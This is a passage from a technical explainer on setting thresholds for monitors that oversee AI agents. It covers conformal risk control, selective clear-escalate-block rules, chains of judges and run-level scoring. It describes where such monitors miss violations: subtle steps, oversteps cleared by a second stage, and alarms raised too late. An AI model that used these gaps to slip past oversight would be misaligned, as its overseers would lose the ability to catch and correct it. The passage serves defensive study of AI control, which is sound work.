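so the calibration violations below the threshold can have at most 30.2 points of harm between them. The company sorts the violations by score and adds up their harm from the bottom.

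| Position from lowest score | Harm | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 10 | 25 |
| 7 | 9 | 34 |

The six lowest-scoring violations can fall below the threshold, but the seventh would take the total harm over 30.2, so the company sets the threshold at the seventh-lowest score. It could leave 30 violations below the threshold if the lowest-scoring ones each had a harm of 1, but only three if each had a harm of 10.

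The 10 points for the unseen violation take up a quarter of the total allowance of 40.2. This share grows with the maximum harm on the scale. With a maximum of 10, the company needs at least 49 calibration violations to meet this limit, and with a maximum of 100 it would need at least 499. A wide scale can still be reasonable. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical imaging example in which missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and missing a normal scan has a loss of 0.1. The paper also proves that if losses have no maximum, no finite sample gives a useful upper bound on the average loss without further assumptions. The operator therefore has to set a maximum harm for a violation.

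A limit on average harm can still allow serious misses. Across the company's 500 violations, a limit of 0.2 points per violation allows an expected 100 points of missed harm, which could be 100 minor incidents or ten leaks of its entire source code. Violations graded 0 don't count toward the limit, so the monitor could miss all of them. A company that wants to limit missed leaks needs a separate limit for them. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found a similar advantage in separate limits when it applied conformal risk control to the fields of AI tool calls. On sets of tools left out of calibration, calibrating each field separately kept violations within a 2% budget in all 24 test conditions, while calibrating on the aggregate did so in 12.

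Losses can also be fractions. *Conformal Risk Control* tests a model that marks polyps in medical images, where the loss is the share of an image's polyp pixels that the model misses. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, and the standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points. An operator could similarly measure the share of a run's forbidden actions that the monitor misses. But if every run contained ten forbidden actions, missing one in each of ten runs would count the same as missing all ten in one run.

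The operator also has to decide which items to average over. *CORA* (2026) applies the rule to agents that operate mobile apps. It assigns a loss of 1 to each harmful action the system executes and averages the loss over all the actions the agent proposes. If only 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, a system that blocks nothing meets a 1% limit on this average. To limit the miss rate, the operator must calibrate on violations alone.

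*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) likewise averages over all requests, grading severity from 0 to 3. Its method decides when to replace a helpful model's answer with a safer one, chosen to minimise harm. The helpful model's answers were on average 0.68 points more severe than the safer answers. With this average excess limited to 0.30, the system stayed within the limit and kept 63% of the model's helpfulness, but it used the safer answer on about 72% of requests.

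### A high-probability limit for graded losses

Bates and colleagues extend the high-probability guarantee to losses of this kind. At each threshold t, the operator computes an upper confidence bound U(t), a number that is at least the true average loss with probability 1 − δ. The operator picks the highest threshold for which U is below α at that threshold and at every stricter one.

This method needs no correction for searching over many thresholds, although such searches usually require one because a threshold may look safe by luck. Let t\* be the threshold at which the true average loss is exactly α. An operator who breaks the limit has chosen a threshold above t\*, so U(t\*) must have been below α. The bound was therefore too low at this one threshold, which happens with probability at most δ. Like the umbrella algorithm, this method assumes that the calibration examples are independent.

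How much the operator loses to caution depends on the bound. The simplest one comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

$$U(t) = \hat R(t) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound uses the better of two sharper inequalities, one of which multiplies a binomial probability by e, about 2.72. For plain misses, the operator can use the binomial probability without this factor. This gives the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound, which leads to the same threshold as the umbrella algorithm. With α and δ both at 5%, the methods allow the following numbers of calibration violations below the threshold.

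| Method | 59 violations | 200 violations | 2,000 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | must flag everything | must flag everything | 45 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 0 | 3 | 79 |
| Exact binomial | 0 | 4 | 83 |
| Conformal risk control (average only) | 2 | 9 | 99 |

With 200 violations and no misses, the simple Hoeffding bound is still 8.7%, and it needs at least 600 violations to certify a 5% limit. Hoeffding-Bentkus comes much closer to the exact bound, but in the bell-curve example with 200 violations, it allows three misses where the exact bound allows four. This raises the typical false alarm rate from 16% to 18%, or about 2,500 more false alarms for the company. Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact bound when the loss can only be 0 or 1.

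The exact binomial bound does not apply to graded losses, and Hoeffding-Bentkus can be very loose because it ignores how much the losses vary. If most missed violations do little harm, the losses vary little, and a bound that accounts for this can be much tighter. Bates and colleagues recommend one by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which estimates the variance as it goes through the calibration examples. In their simulations, it beat the other valid bounds on every graded loss they tried. They also tested a bound based on the bell-curve approximation for averages. It sometimes failed to give the promised confidence, especially when the true average loss was small, as a monitor's operator would want.

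Bates and colleagues suggest using a calibration set large enough to bring the bound within 10% of the true loss. In their simulations this took around 1,000 examples for a 10% limit, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. Few operators will have that many real violations. With fewer, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold will be stricter than necessary.

### When a stricter threshold can make things worse

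A stricter threshold does not always reduce the loss an operator cares about. If it sends reviewers more flags than they can read carefully, they may overlook violations they would otherwise have caught. Lowering the threshold can also raise or lower the share of flags that are false. If the operator is choosing a prompt for a language-model monitor as well as a threshold, the options have no natural order from lax to strict.

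The proof of conformal risk control then fails at step 5, and the average loss can be close to its maximum whatever limit the operator chose. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) examines the artificial example behind this result. Every setting except the last has a true average loss above the limit, and the measured losses at different settings are independent. The rule checks the settings in order and chooses the first that looks safe. Suppose there are 100 calibration examples, the limit is 10% and the unsafe settings have a true loss of 20%. Each unsafe setting has about a 0.2% chance of looking safe. With 100 settings, the average loss is about 4%, but with 1,000 it is about 18%, because at least one unsafe setting will probably look safe by luck.

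One remedy in *Conformal Risk Control* is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The new loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so the theorem applies. This remedy can be very conservative if the original loss rises a lot as the threshold gets stricter.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of setting as a series of hypothesis tests. The operator lists the candidate settings in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its true loss is above α. The p-value bounds the probability of seeing calibration losses this low if the hypothesis were true. The method certifies the settings, if any, whose p-values are small enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting has a true loss of at most α. The operator can then pick any of them, such as the one with the fewest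 false alarms, and the guarantee holds even if the same data guided that choice. The method can also test several limits together, for example on misses and false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to account for testing many settings, divides δ by the number of settings. With 100 combinations of prompt and threshold and δ = 5%, each p-value must be at most 0.05%. To be certified for a 5% limit, a combination could then miss at most one of 200 calibration violations, whereas a single threshold tested alone could miss four. Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing δ. Before looking at the calibration data, the operator orders the settings, starting with those most likely to be safe, then tests each at the full 5% until one fails. A setting can then miss four violations and pass, but no setting after the first failure can be certified.

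Aldirawi and colleagues instead keep the conformal rule and calculate how far its average loss can exceed the limit. With m candidate settings and n independent calibration examples, and provided that the last setting has a true average loss within the limit, the average loss is at most α + D, where

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}} .$$

This excess is of order √(log m / n), so it grows only slowly as settings are added but is large when the calibration set is small. With 100 settings, D is 1.8 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 5.6 points for 1,000. To keep the original limit, the operator can run the rule at α − D, if the last setting also meets that stricter limit. But with 200 violations, D is 12.6 points, so the correction cannot deliver a 5% limit, which would take nearly 1,300 violations even before allowing for any misses. *Learn then Test* can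 still certify a 5% limit with 200, so it is the better choice for most monitors when violations are scarce.

Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the conformal rule can exceed its limit by an amount of this order, so a better proof could not remove the excess, though a better selection rule might. In an object detection test with 2,500 calibration images and 200 thresholds, the uncorrected rule's average loss stayed close to the 33% target. Its loss exceeded the target in about 48% of data splits, which a guarantee on the average allows, compared with about 1% for the corrected rule. Because the uncorrected rule's average was already about right, the correction mostly added a safety margin in this test.

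Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead considers how much the true loss of the chosen setting would change if one example were added to or removed from the calibration set. If the change is small, the average loss stays close to the limit. Aldirawi and colleagues note that in practice the operator usually has to estimate this change by resampling the data, while their own correction requires only m, n and the loss's maximum.

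None of this is necessary for plain misses with one fixed monitor and one threshold, because lowering the threshold can never create a miss.

### Experiments on language-model monitors

Schirmer and colleagues tested both the average rule and the high-probability rule on three data sets.

| Data set | What counts as unsafe | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct | A wrong final answer | A Qwen model that rates each reasoning step |
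| Anthropic Red Teaming, conversations of several turns | A successful attack on the model | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier |
| FineHarm, single exchanges | Harmful output | A small Qwen model fine-tuned to detect harm word by word |

When the limit was on false alarms, both rules stayed within it, and the average rule caught more unsafe outputs. On MATH, both rules raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, earlier than more complex monitors based on sequential tests. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on FineHarm, where the classifier was trained for the task, but less than 80% on the red-teaming conversations, where the scores came from Llama Guard. At a false alarm limit near 30%, detection on Mistral's solutions fell from over 90% to about 50% when Mistral's own confidence in its words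 replaced the Qwen ratings.

In an appendix, Schirmer and colleagues tested the limit on misses using MATH. They calibrated only on wrong solutions. Because one suspicious step is enough to flag a solution, calibration amounts to ranking these solutions by their most suspicious step and counting up from the least suspicious solution. Both rules kept misses within the limit.

The false alarm rate was higher for Claude than for Mistral. Schirmer and colleagues link this to the fact that Claude solved 90% of the problems and Mistral only 26%. Solving more problems doesn't by itself raise the false alarm rate, which is measured only on correct solutions, but it leaves fewer wrong solutions to calibrate on. Among 1,000 solutions, about 100 of Claude's would be wrong and about 740 of Mistral's. With a 5% limit and δ = 5%, the exact binomial bound would allow only 1% of Claude's wrong solutions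 below the threshold, but about 3.5% of Mistral's. A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder for the monitor to spot. Either effect would make it harder to monitor capable agents that rarely misbehave.

Schirmer and colleagues used the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound for the high-probability rule. Because a missed wrong answer is a yes-or-no loss, they could have used the exact bound instead, which would have allowed a slightly less strict threshold and avoided some of the false alarms. More importantly, they tested the limit on misses only on mathematics, where nobody was trying to hide an error from the monitor. Their tests on harmful content limited false alarms rather than misses.

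Schirmer and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that, to their knowledge, no existing tool for monitoring language models guaranteed a limit on missed detections. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) had already used conformal risk control to guarantee a minimum average recall for a detector of false statements by language models, and it likewise calibrated only on false statements. That detector judges short finished answers, so Schirmer and colleagues may still be right about monitors that follow an output as it is generated. Guaranteed limits on misses are older outside language models. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), which controls the miss rate of camera-based fire alarms, cites work by Luo and colleagues that gave warning systems in robotics a provable limit on misses.

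Later work on language-model monitors still focuses on false alarms. Gao certifies a limit on them, and so does *ConformalGuard* (2026), which uses language models as classifiers to decide whether to allow an action. With a 1% limit, *ConformalGuard* cut the false alarm rate of a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 from 4.0% to 0.8%, but raised its miss rate from 6% to 12.5%. For a classifier based on GPT-4o, the miss rate rose from 11% to 44%.

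## Selective prediction: clearing only what the monitor is sure of and escalating the rest

A strict limit on misses makes a monitor flag thousands of harmless runs. With a single threshold, the operator has to treat every flagged run the same way, and blocking them all would stop a lot of useful work. The monitor can instead decide only the cases it has high confidence in and escalate the rest to a better model or a person. Statisticians call this a *reject option*, because the classifier can leave an item unclassified. Machine learning researchers usually call it *selective prediction* or selective classification.

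### From Chow's rule to risk and coverage

In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for deciding when a classifier should answer, if we have the exact probability that each answer is correct. The classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below a cut-off, which depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

A monitor can mistakenly clear a violation or block a harmless run, so it has two cut-offs. Suppose that escalating a run carries a loss of 1, blocking a harmless run a loss of 5, and missing a violation a loss of 1,000. If p is the probability that a run is a violation, the average loss is 1,000p for clearing it and 5(1 − p) for blocking it. Clearing therefore has the lowest average loss when p is below 0.1%, blocking when p is above 80%, and escalating in between.

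Few operators know these costs or have probabilities they can trust. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of disengaging a car's autopilot, where it is hard to put a price on either mistake. They work instead with two quantities defined by El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. *Coverage* is the share of all items that the classifier decides, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those items alone. If g(x) is 1 when the classifier decides item x and 0 when it declines, then

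$$\text{coverage} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\text{loss}(X)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]} .$$

The operator sets a limit on selective risk and looks for the rule with the highest coverage within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this problem with Chow's, where the costs are given.

A lower risk usually means less coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the extreme case, in which the classifier may never be wrong. They assumed that some rule in a known family labels every item correctly. The classifier answers only when every rule in the family that fits the training data assigns the same label. For a finite family, the share of items it declines shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. For an infinite family, such as all linear classifiers, it must decline every item under some distributions.

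### A threshold search with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv take a trained classifier with any confidence score and search for a threshold that keeps selective risk within a limit. For a monitor that either clears a run or escalates it, a low suspicion score counts as high confidence, and the search works as follows.

1. Sort the m labelled runs, violations and harmless runs together, by suspicion score.
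2. Try the score in the middle of the list as a threshold. Count the runs it would clear and the violations among them.
3. From these two counts, compute the exact binomial upper bound on the share of violations among cleared runs.
4. If the bound is under the limit, raise the threshold to clear more runs. Otherwise lower it.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time. This takes log₂ m steps, rounded up, or 13 steps for 5,000 runs.

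Any of these tests might pass by luck, so the method divides δ by the number of steps. In one experiment, an image classifier with an overall error rate of about 6.5% had to keep its error below 1% with 99.9% confidence. After calibration on about 5,000 images, it classified 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

The published proof treats each threshold in the search as fixed in advance, but the search picks later thresholds based on labels it has already used. An operator who wants a firmer guarantee can instead divide δ by the total number of candidate thresholds, which makes the test stricter.

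### Clear, escalate or block

A monitor with two thresholds clears runs that score below the lower one, blocks runs that score at or above the upper one, and escalates those in between. The lower threshold has the same role as the single threshold in the umbrella algorithm, so the operator can set it from labelled violations alone. The upper threshold determines how many harmless runs the monitor blocks without further review. The same binomial bound applies to it with the two classes swapped, and harmless runs are plentiful. At δ = 5%, 2,995 harmless calibration runs are enough to certify that the monitor blocks at most 0.1% of harmless runs.

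In the earlier example, the scores of violations and harmless runs follow bell curves three standard deviations apart. The operator sets the lower threshold from 200 violations, with α and δ both at 5%, and puts the upper threshold above the scores of 99.9% of harmless runs. A typical result for the company's traffic would be as follows.

| | Cleared | Escalated | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 12 | 256 | 232 |
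| Harmless runs | 84,000 | 15,400 | 100 |

The monitor decides 84% of the traffic on its own and wrongly blocks only 100 runs. But catching more than half of the violations now depends on the judge who receives the escalated runs, and the 5% limit on the lower threshold doesn't cover that judge's mistakes. It also doesn't ensure that anyone has time to read the 15,000 escalated runs.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, built a system of this kind for alarms that signal ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. The system retains each alarm, suppresses it or defers it for review. Suppressing a genuine alarm corresponds to clearing a run that contains a violation. Of the 5,037 alarms in their data, 71% were false. They required, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of suppressed alarms be genuine. On a test set of 482 alarms, the worst of three versions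 of the system suppressed 256 of the 345 false alarms and three of the 137 genuine ones. The guarantee assumes that alarms are independent, which is doubtful here because each recording contributed more than two alarms on average.

### The omission rate and the miss rate

For a monitor that clears runs, selective risk is the omission rate. If the company cleared every run, it would miss every violation, yet its omission rate would be only 0.5%. Suppose it used a selective method to find the highest coverage with a selective risk of at most 1%. Given enough labelled runs, the method would clear all 100,000 runs, and its guarantee would still be valid.

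Counting the missed violations in two ways links the two rates. They are a share of all violations and also a share of all cleared items, so

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{omission rate} \times \text{share of items cleared}}{\text{base rate}} .$$

At the company's original threshold, the monitor cleared 95.5% of runs with an omission rate of 0.026%, which gives a miss rate of 5%. The operator needs no labels to calculate the share of runs cleared, but has to estimate the base rate. They need a lower confidence bound on the base rate to convert a limit on the omission rate into a limit on the miss rate, and an upper confidence bound to convert the other way.

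The share of genuine alarms missed can rise much faster than the permitted omission rate, even when positives are common. Across Syed and Yasaei's repeated development runs, the system silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms (2.4%) with a 5% omission budget and 690 (16%) with a 10% budget. Doubling the budget multiplied the misses by more than six because the system also suppressed far more alarms overall.

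Calibration data for the miss rate need only contain violations, but data for the omission rate must contain violations and harmless runs in the same proportions as real traffic. If half of the calibration runs were violations, the company's monitor would appear to have an omission rate of 5%, almost 200 times the true figure.

Someone about to rely on a cleared item, for example by merging an agent's code into a product, wants to know the chance that this item is a violation. The operator should therefore certify the omission rate, and check it again whenever the base rate may have risen. Anyone who wants to know how likely a misbehaving agent is to be caught needs the miss rate, and a claim that a monitor makes an AI system safe to deploy normally depends on it too.

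Certifying the miss rate through the omission rate takes about as many labels as certifying it directly from random traffic. To show a miss rate below 5% this way, the company would need an omission rate below 0.026%. At δ = 5%, that takes more than 11,400 randomly chosen cleared runs with no violations among them. The umbrella algorithm needs only 59 violations, but finding them would mean checking about 11,800 random runs. It saves labels only if the violations come from another source, such as past incidents or red-teaming, and then they have to resemble future violations.

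Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied a clear-or-escalate system with a limit on misses in *When accuracy hides risk*. Before the surgeon places the first clip in a gallbladder removal, the system either confirms that the anatomy is properly exposed or asks the surgeon to check. A miss is an inadequate view that the system confirms. When calibrated in the standard way to a 10% average limit on misses, the system confirmed eight of the 39 disputed videos, those that only one of three experts had judged adequate. A separate high-probability limit for disputed videos reduced this to two, but the share of adequate videos confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%.

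Better recognition may not solve this problem. Xiang and colleagues prove that, under a simple model of expert disagreement, the rule that confirms the most adequate videos at a given average limit also confirms the most disputed ones. The same could be true of violations that reviewers disagree about. An operator who records disagreement in the calibration set can certify a separate limit for disputed violations without recognising them in live traffic.

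### Searching without fooling oneself

The omission rate is harder to limit than the miss rate because the group of cleared runs changes with the threshold. A stricter threshold may clear safer runs, but it also leaves fewer labelled examples to show that they are safer.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested the obvious rule, which clears as many items as possible while keeping the measured error among cleared calibration examples within the budget. They simulated scores from two bell curves 1.5 standard deviations apart, calibrated on 200 examples, and repeated the test 100 times at each base rate. With a 5% budget, the rule exceeded the budget in 49% of trials at a 10% base rate, 73% at 30% and 70% at 50%.

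The Hoeffding bound, corrected for the search, never exceeded the budget, but in eight of nine combinations of base rate and budget it certified no coverage, so the system would have escalated everything. The exception was a 10% base rate with a 20% budget, which the system could have met by clearing everything. The exact binomial bound did better in several settings, but with a 5% budget its average coverage was still below 1%.

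Zhou and Wang explain these failures with a short calculation. They divide δ = 10% evenly among 200 candidate thresholds, so each is tested at 0.05%. To certify an error rate of at most 5% among cleared examples, the exact bound needs at least 149 cleared examples with no errors. Hoeffding's bound needs 1,520, more than seven times the size of the whole calibration set. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the exact bound would need only 45.

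The correction is useful but has a significant drawback. Syed and Yasaei compared three ways to choose among 59 thresholds with a 5% budget, over 15 training runs.

| Method | Runs where it chose a threshold | Runs that then broke the budget on new alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error only | 15 | 10 |
| Exact bound, no correction | 14 | 3 |
| Exact bound, corrected for 59 tests | 14 | 0 |

Listing fewer candidates makes the correction smaller. Syed and Yasaei first listed 885 combinations of a suspicion threshold and a signal-quality threshold. When they chose the policy on one part of the data and certified it on another, they obtained a certificate in only one of 15 runs. With a list of 30 suspicion thresholds, they obtained certificates in seven runs. Using separate data to choose the list raised this to eight, although they devised that method after seeing the long list do badly.

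Fixed sequence testing avoids the multiple-testing correction by stopping at the first failure. But if it starts with the strictest threshold, it may stop immediately because that threshold clears too few calibration examples to pass the test. In 15 of Syed and Yasaei's 18 runs, the strictest threshold cleared none. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reduces this problem by considering only thresholds that accept at least 20 calibration examples.

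Fixed sequence testing avoids the need for a correction for multiple tests only if it stops at the first threshold that fails. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, argue that fixed sequence testing makes a correction unnecessary, but their search starts with the threshold that accepts the most inputs and continues past failures until one passes. Each extra threshold tested is another chance to pass by luck.

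### Misses add up along a chain of judges

Escalation often goes through several judges, from cheap to expensive. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gave an early guarantee for such a chain, using models that are long out of date. The judges predicted which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Mistral-7B judged first and passed cases it was unsure of to GPT-3.5, which passed its own doubtful cases to GPT-4. If GPT-4 was unsure too, the chain gave no verdict. Each model imitated several human annotators, and the more those imitations agreed, the higher its measured confidence.

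The target was 85% agreement with human preferences, with δ = 10% and 500 calibration examples. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chain met the target 91% of the time. It gave a verdict on 63% of comparisons, and GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts. When GPT-4 alone judged every comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time and never met the target. GPT-4 with a threshold taken directly from the calibration data met the target in 54% of splits. The chain also tended to decline comparisons that people disagreed about.

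Jung and colleagues divide δ among the judges but give each one the full permitted error rate. This works because the chain's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates on the cases they decide, so it can't exceed the highest of those rates. The same is true of the omission rate. If each judge in a chain clears runs with an omission rate of at most 0.02%, the whole chain's omission rate is also at most 0.02%.

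Misses instead add up, because later judges never see a violation that the first judge clears, and each can miss more of the rest. If one judge misses 5% of violations and the next misses 5% of those it receives, the chain misses 5% + 0.95 × 5% = 9.75%, or about 49 of the company's 500. The second stage of Anthropic's coding-agent monitor raised misses from 6.6% to 17%, so it must have cleared about 11% of the oversteps that reached it.

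The operator of a two-stage chain therefore has to split both α and δ. Let S₁ and S₂ be the two judges' scores for a violation and t₁ and t₂ their thresholds. The chain misses the violation only if at least one judge scores it below the threshold, so

$$P(\text{miss}) \;\le\; P(S_1 < t_1) + P(S_2 < t_2) \;\le\; \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 .$$

This is a union bound, meaning that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. For an overall limit of 5% with 95% confidence, the operator could proceed as follows.

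1. Have both judges score every calibration violation, including those the first judge would clear.
2. Set t₁ with the umbrella algorithm, at α₁ = 2.5% and δ₁ = 2.5%.
3. Set t₂ in the same way from the second judge's scores, at α₂ = 2.5% and δ₂ = 2.5%.

Each limit fails with probability at most 2.5%, so by a second union bound both hold with probability at least 95%. This is true even if the two judges make related mistakes and the operator uses the same violations to set both thresholds.

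Splitting the limit between two judges is a large disadvantage when there are few calibration violations. Each judge needs at least 146 of them, while a single threshold at the full limit needs 59. With 200, neither judge's threshold can have any violations below it, while a single monitor's threshold could have four. With 2,000, each judge's threshold can have 36 below it, for a total of 72, compared with 83 for a single monitor.

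The operator can avoid the split by calibrating the whole chain as one monitor. Before looking at the calibration violations, they list threshold pairs, lowering both thresholds from each pair to the next. Moving down the list can only reduce the chain's misses, so the ordinary binomial bound applies to its final decisions. With 200 calibration violations, up to four may get through the chain. If a person makes the last decision, any violations that person misses also count.

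### When no useful threshold can be certified

Sometimes a system is safe enough at its chosen threshold, but the operator has too few labels to prove it. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate the chance that a calibration set will produce a certificate. Suppose a threshold clears n calibration items and the permitted error rate among them is α. The binomial bound allows some largest number of errors, e\*. If the true error rate is r, the operator gets the certificate with probability

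$$P(\text{Binomial}(n, r) \le e^*) .$$

With a 10% limit on the error rate, a true error rate of 5% and δ = 5%, an operator needs 179 cleared examples to have an 80% chance of getting a certificate. To certify fifty groups at once, such as fifty tools, they need 450 examples per group. The gap between the true error rate and the limit affects the sample size much more than the number of groups does. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 examples.

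Merging groups reduces the number of labels needed, but deciding which to merge also takes data. In Priye and colleagues' simulations, a planner given the true error rates raised average coverage by 16 percentage points over a simple scheme that balanced group sizes. A planner that estimated the rates from data gained only half a point. Building candidate groupings on one part of the data and choosing between them on another gained six points. A certificate for a merged group also doesn't guarantee anything about each individual tool in it.

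A larger calibration set doesn't help if the score separates violations from harmless items too poorly. Uddin and colleagues give an exact condition for a limit on the error rate among accepted items. In a monitor's terms, an omission rate of at most α is possible only if some threshold satisfies

$$\frac{\text{share of harmless items cleared}}{\text{share of violations cleared}} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{base rate}}{1-\text{base rate}} \times \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} .$$

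In the intensive-care data, 28.6% of alarms were genuine. To meet a 5% budget, the system's suppression rate for false alarms has to be at least 7.6 times its rate for genuine ones. A 1% budget requires a ratio of about 40. Using 59 candidate thresholds, Syed and Yasaei estimated how many labelled alarms each budget would need before all 15 of their development runs produced a certificate.

| Permitted share of genuine alarms among those suppressed | Calibration alarms needed |
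|---|---|
| 10% | 500 |
| 5% | 2,000 |
| 2% | more than 8,000 |
| 1% | no number is enough |

They had 1,555. The 1% budget could not be met because more than 1% of the suppressed alarms were genuine, even at the smallest useful volume. These are projections from the scores they observed, and a better model could change the result.

You can't tell from AUROC whether a target is feasible, because the condition has to hold at only one threshold. Uddin and colleagues' system decides which inputs to send to a simpler model. In one test, its score had an AUROC of 0.57, yet the system could send 24% of inputs to the simpler model under a 20% limit on bad outcomes.

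Kotte calculates how much a system must decline even if its confidence score is perfect and it declines only wrong answers. If its overall error rate is μ and the error rate among the answers it gives may not exceed α, it must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all items. On one question-answering data set, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% limit would require them to decline at least about 78% of questions.

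Kotte then tried to certify six open-weight models on eight data sets, using up to six confidence scores and limits from 5% to 20%. Of 716 combinations, the Hoeffding bound certified 51, a bound that uses the variance of the losses certified 72, and a sequential betting method certified 80. Most of these successes were easy cases, as 72 of the 80 came from the 88 combinations where the losses varied least. On a task of extracting structured data, the models averaged only 3% error and could meet the limits without declining anything. Every case certified by combining scores could also be certified with one score alone.

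For a monitor, the overall error rate in Kotte's formula becomes the base rate, so the minimum is small when violations are rare. If the score were perfect, the company would have to escalate or block only about 400 runs to reduce its omission rate from 0.5% to 0.1%. The practical obstacle is that an imperfect score also flags thousands of harmless runs.

An operator can always meet a limit on the miss rate by flagging every run, but a monitor whose scores don't separate violations from harmless runs does little better than that. If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, a threshold that misses 5% of violations also clears only 5% of harmless runs. The company would have to escalate or block about 94,500 of its 99,500 harmless runs.

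## Monitoring agents that act over many steps

A monitor that scores an agent's actions one at a time produces many scores per run, but the methods for setting a threshold need one score per violation. The operator therefore has to choose the unit of decision before calibrating. For agents, this unit is usually the whole run, because harm often comes from several steps together and a reviewer has to read the run to judge any one step.

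### One score for the whole run

Schirmer and colleagues' single-threshold monitor flags a run as soon as any step's score reaches the threshold, so it misses a violating run only if every step's score stays below it. Calibration therefore uses each run's highest score, and the binomial bound applies as usual.

Calibrating on single steps limits the error rate per step, not per run, and false alarms compound over a run. Gao calculates that if the false alarm rate is 5% per step and the steps are independent, the monitor flags 22.6% of harmless five-step runs, 40.1% of ten-step runs and 64.2% of twenty-step runs. If all the company's runs had ten steps, the monitor would wrongly flag about 39,900 of them. Steps in a real run are seldom independent, and without that assumption the rate for ten steps could be anything from 5%, if the alarms always fall in the same runs, to 50%, if no run ever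 has two. More data on single steps cannot narrow that range.

A monitor can also meet a limit on missed violating steps while missing a much larger share of violating runs. Suppose 80 violating runs contain five blatant violating steps each, and another 20 contain one subtle violating step each. A monitor that catches all the blatant steps and none of the subtle ones misses 20 of the 420 violating steps (4.8%) but 20 of the 100 violating runs (20%).

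Sometimes one alarm per run isn't enough. If ten steps each send a different customer's data to an outsider, and a flag blocks only the step it falls on, then catching nine of them still leaves a leak. A 5% miss rate per step allows a leak in up to 50% of such runs. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) describes the standard remedy of dividing the limit by the number of steps. To keep leaks to 5% of runs, the limit per step becomes 0.5%, and certifying that at δ = 5% takes at least 598 independent violating steps. If the threshold is calibrated on whole runs instead, 59 independent violating runs are enough. Each run's score is then the lowest score among its violating steps, because the monitor catches all of them only if that score reaches the threshold.

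Dividing the limit makes sense mainly when the parts of a system come from different suppliers and nobody can score them all on the same examples. It is stricter than necessary if errors tend to occur in the same runs, but this overlap is hard to exploit. Li tested two-stage systems that detect network attacks and then identify them. A certificate built from separate records of the two stages, plus a bound on how often both failed together, improved on the simple sum by only 0.6% on average, whereas auditing the two stages together improved on it by 13.7%.

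The highest score isn't the only way to summarise a run. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, combine step scores between 0 and 1 into

$$S_{\text{run}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{T} (1 - S_j),$$

where T is the number of steps. This picks up several moderately suspicious steps that no single threshold would catch. It also rises with length, so twenty steps that each score 0.05 give a run score of 0.64, more than a single step that scores 0.6. The guarantee is valid for either summary, but the choice affects which harmless runs the monitor flags. Opoku and Banahene's own limit applies to the share of all runs that are both accepted and faulty, so it isn't a limit on the miss rate.

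### Alarms that come too late

An alarm raised after an agent has wiped a database may help an investigator, but it doesn't save the data. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured when monitors of coding agents raise their alarms. They had language models write runs based on 127 real incident patterns, and marked the step at which each violation began. A guardrail with 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the violating runs. But only 23% of those alarms came at the start of the violation or within the next three steps, about the same as random timing, and more than three-quarters came before the agent had done anything wrong. So the guardrail gave a timely alarm in about 20% of violating runs (23% of 86%). Its miss rate is 14% if any alarm counts and about 80% if only timely ones do.

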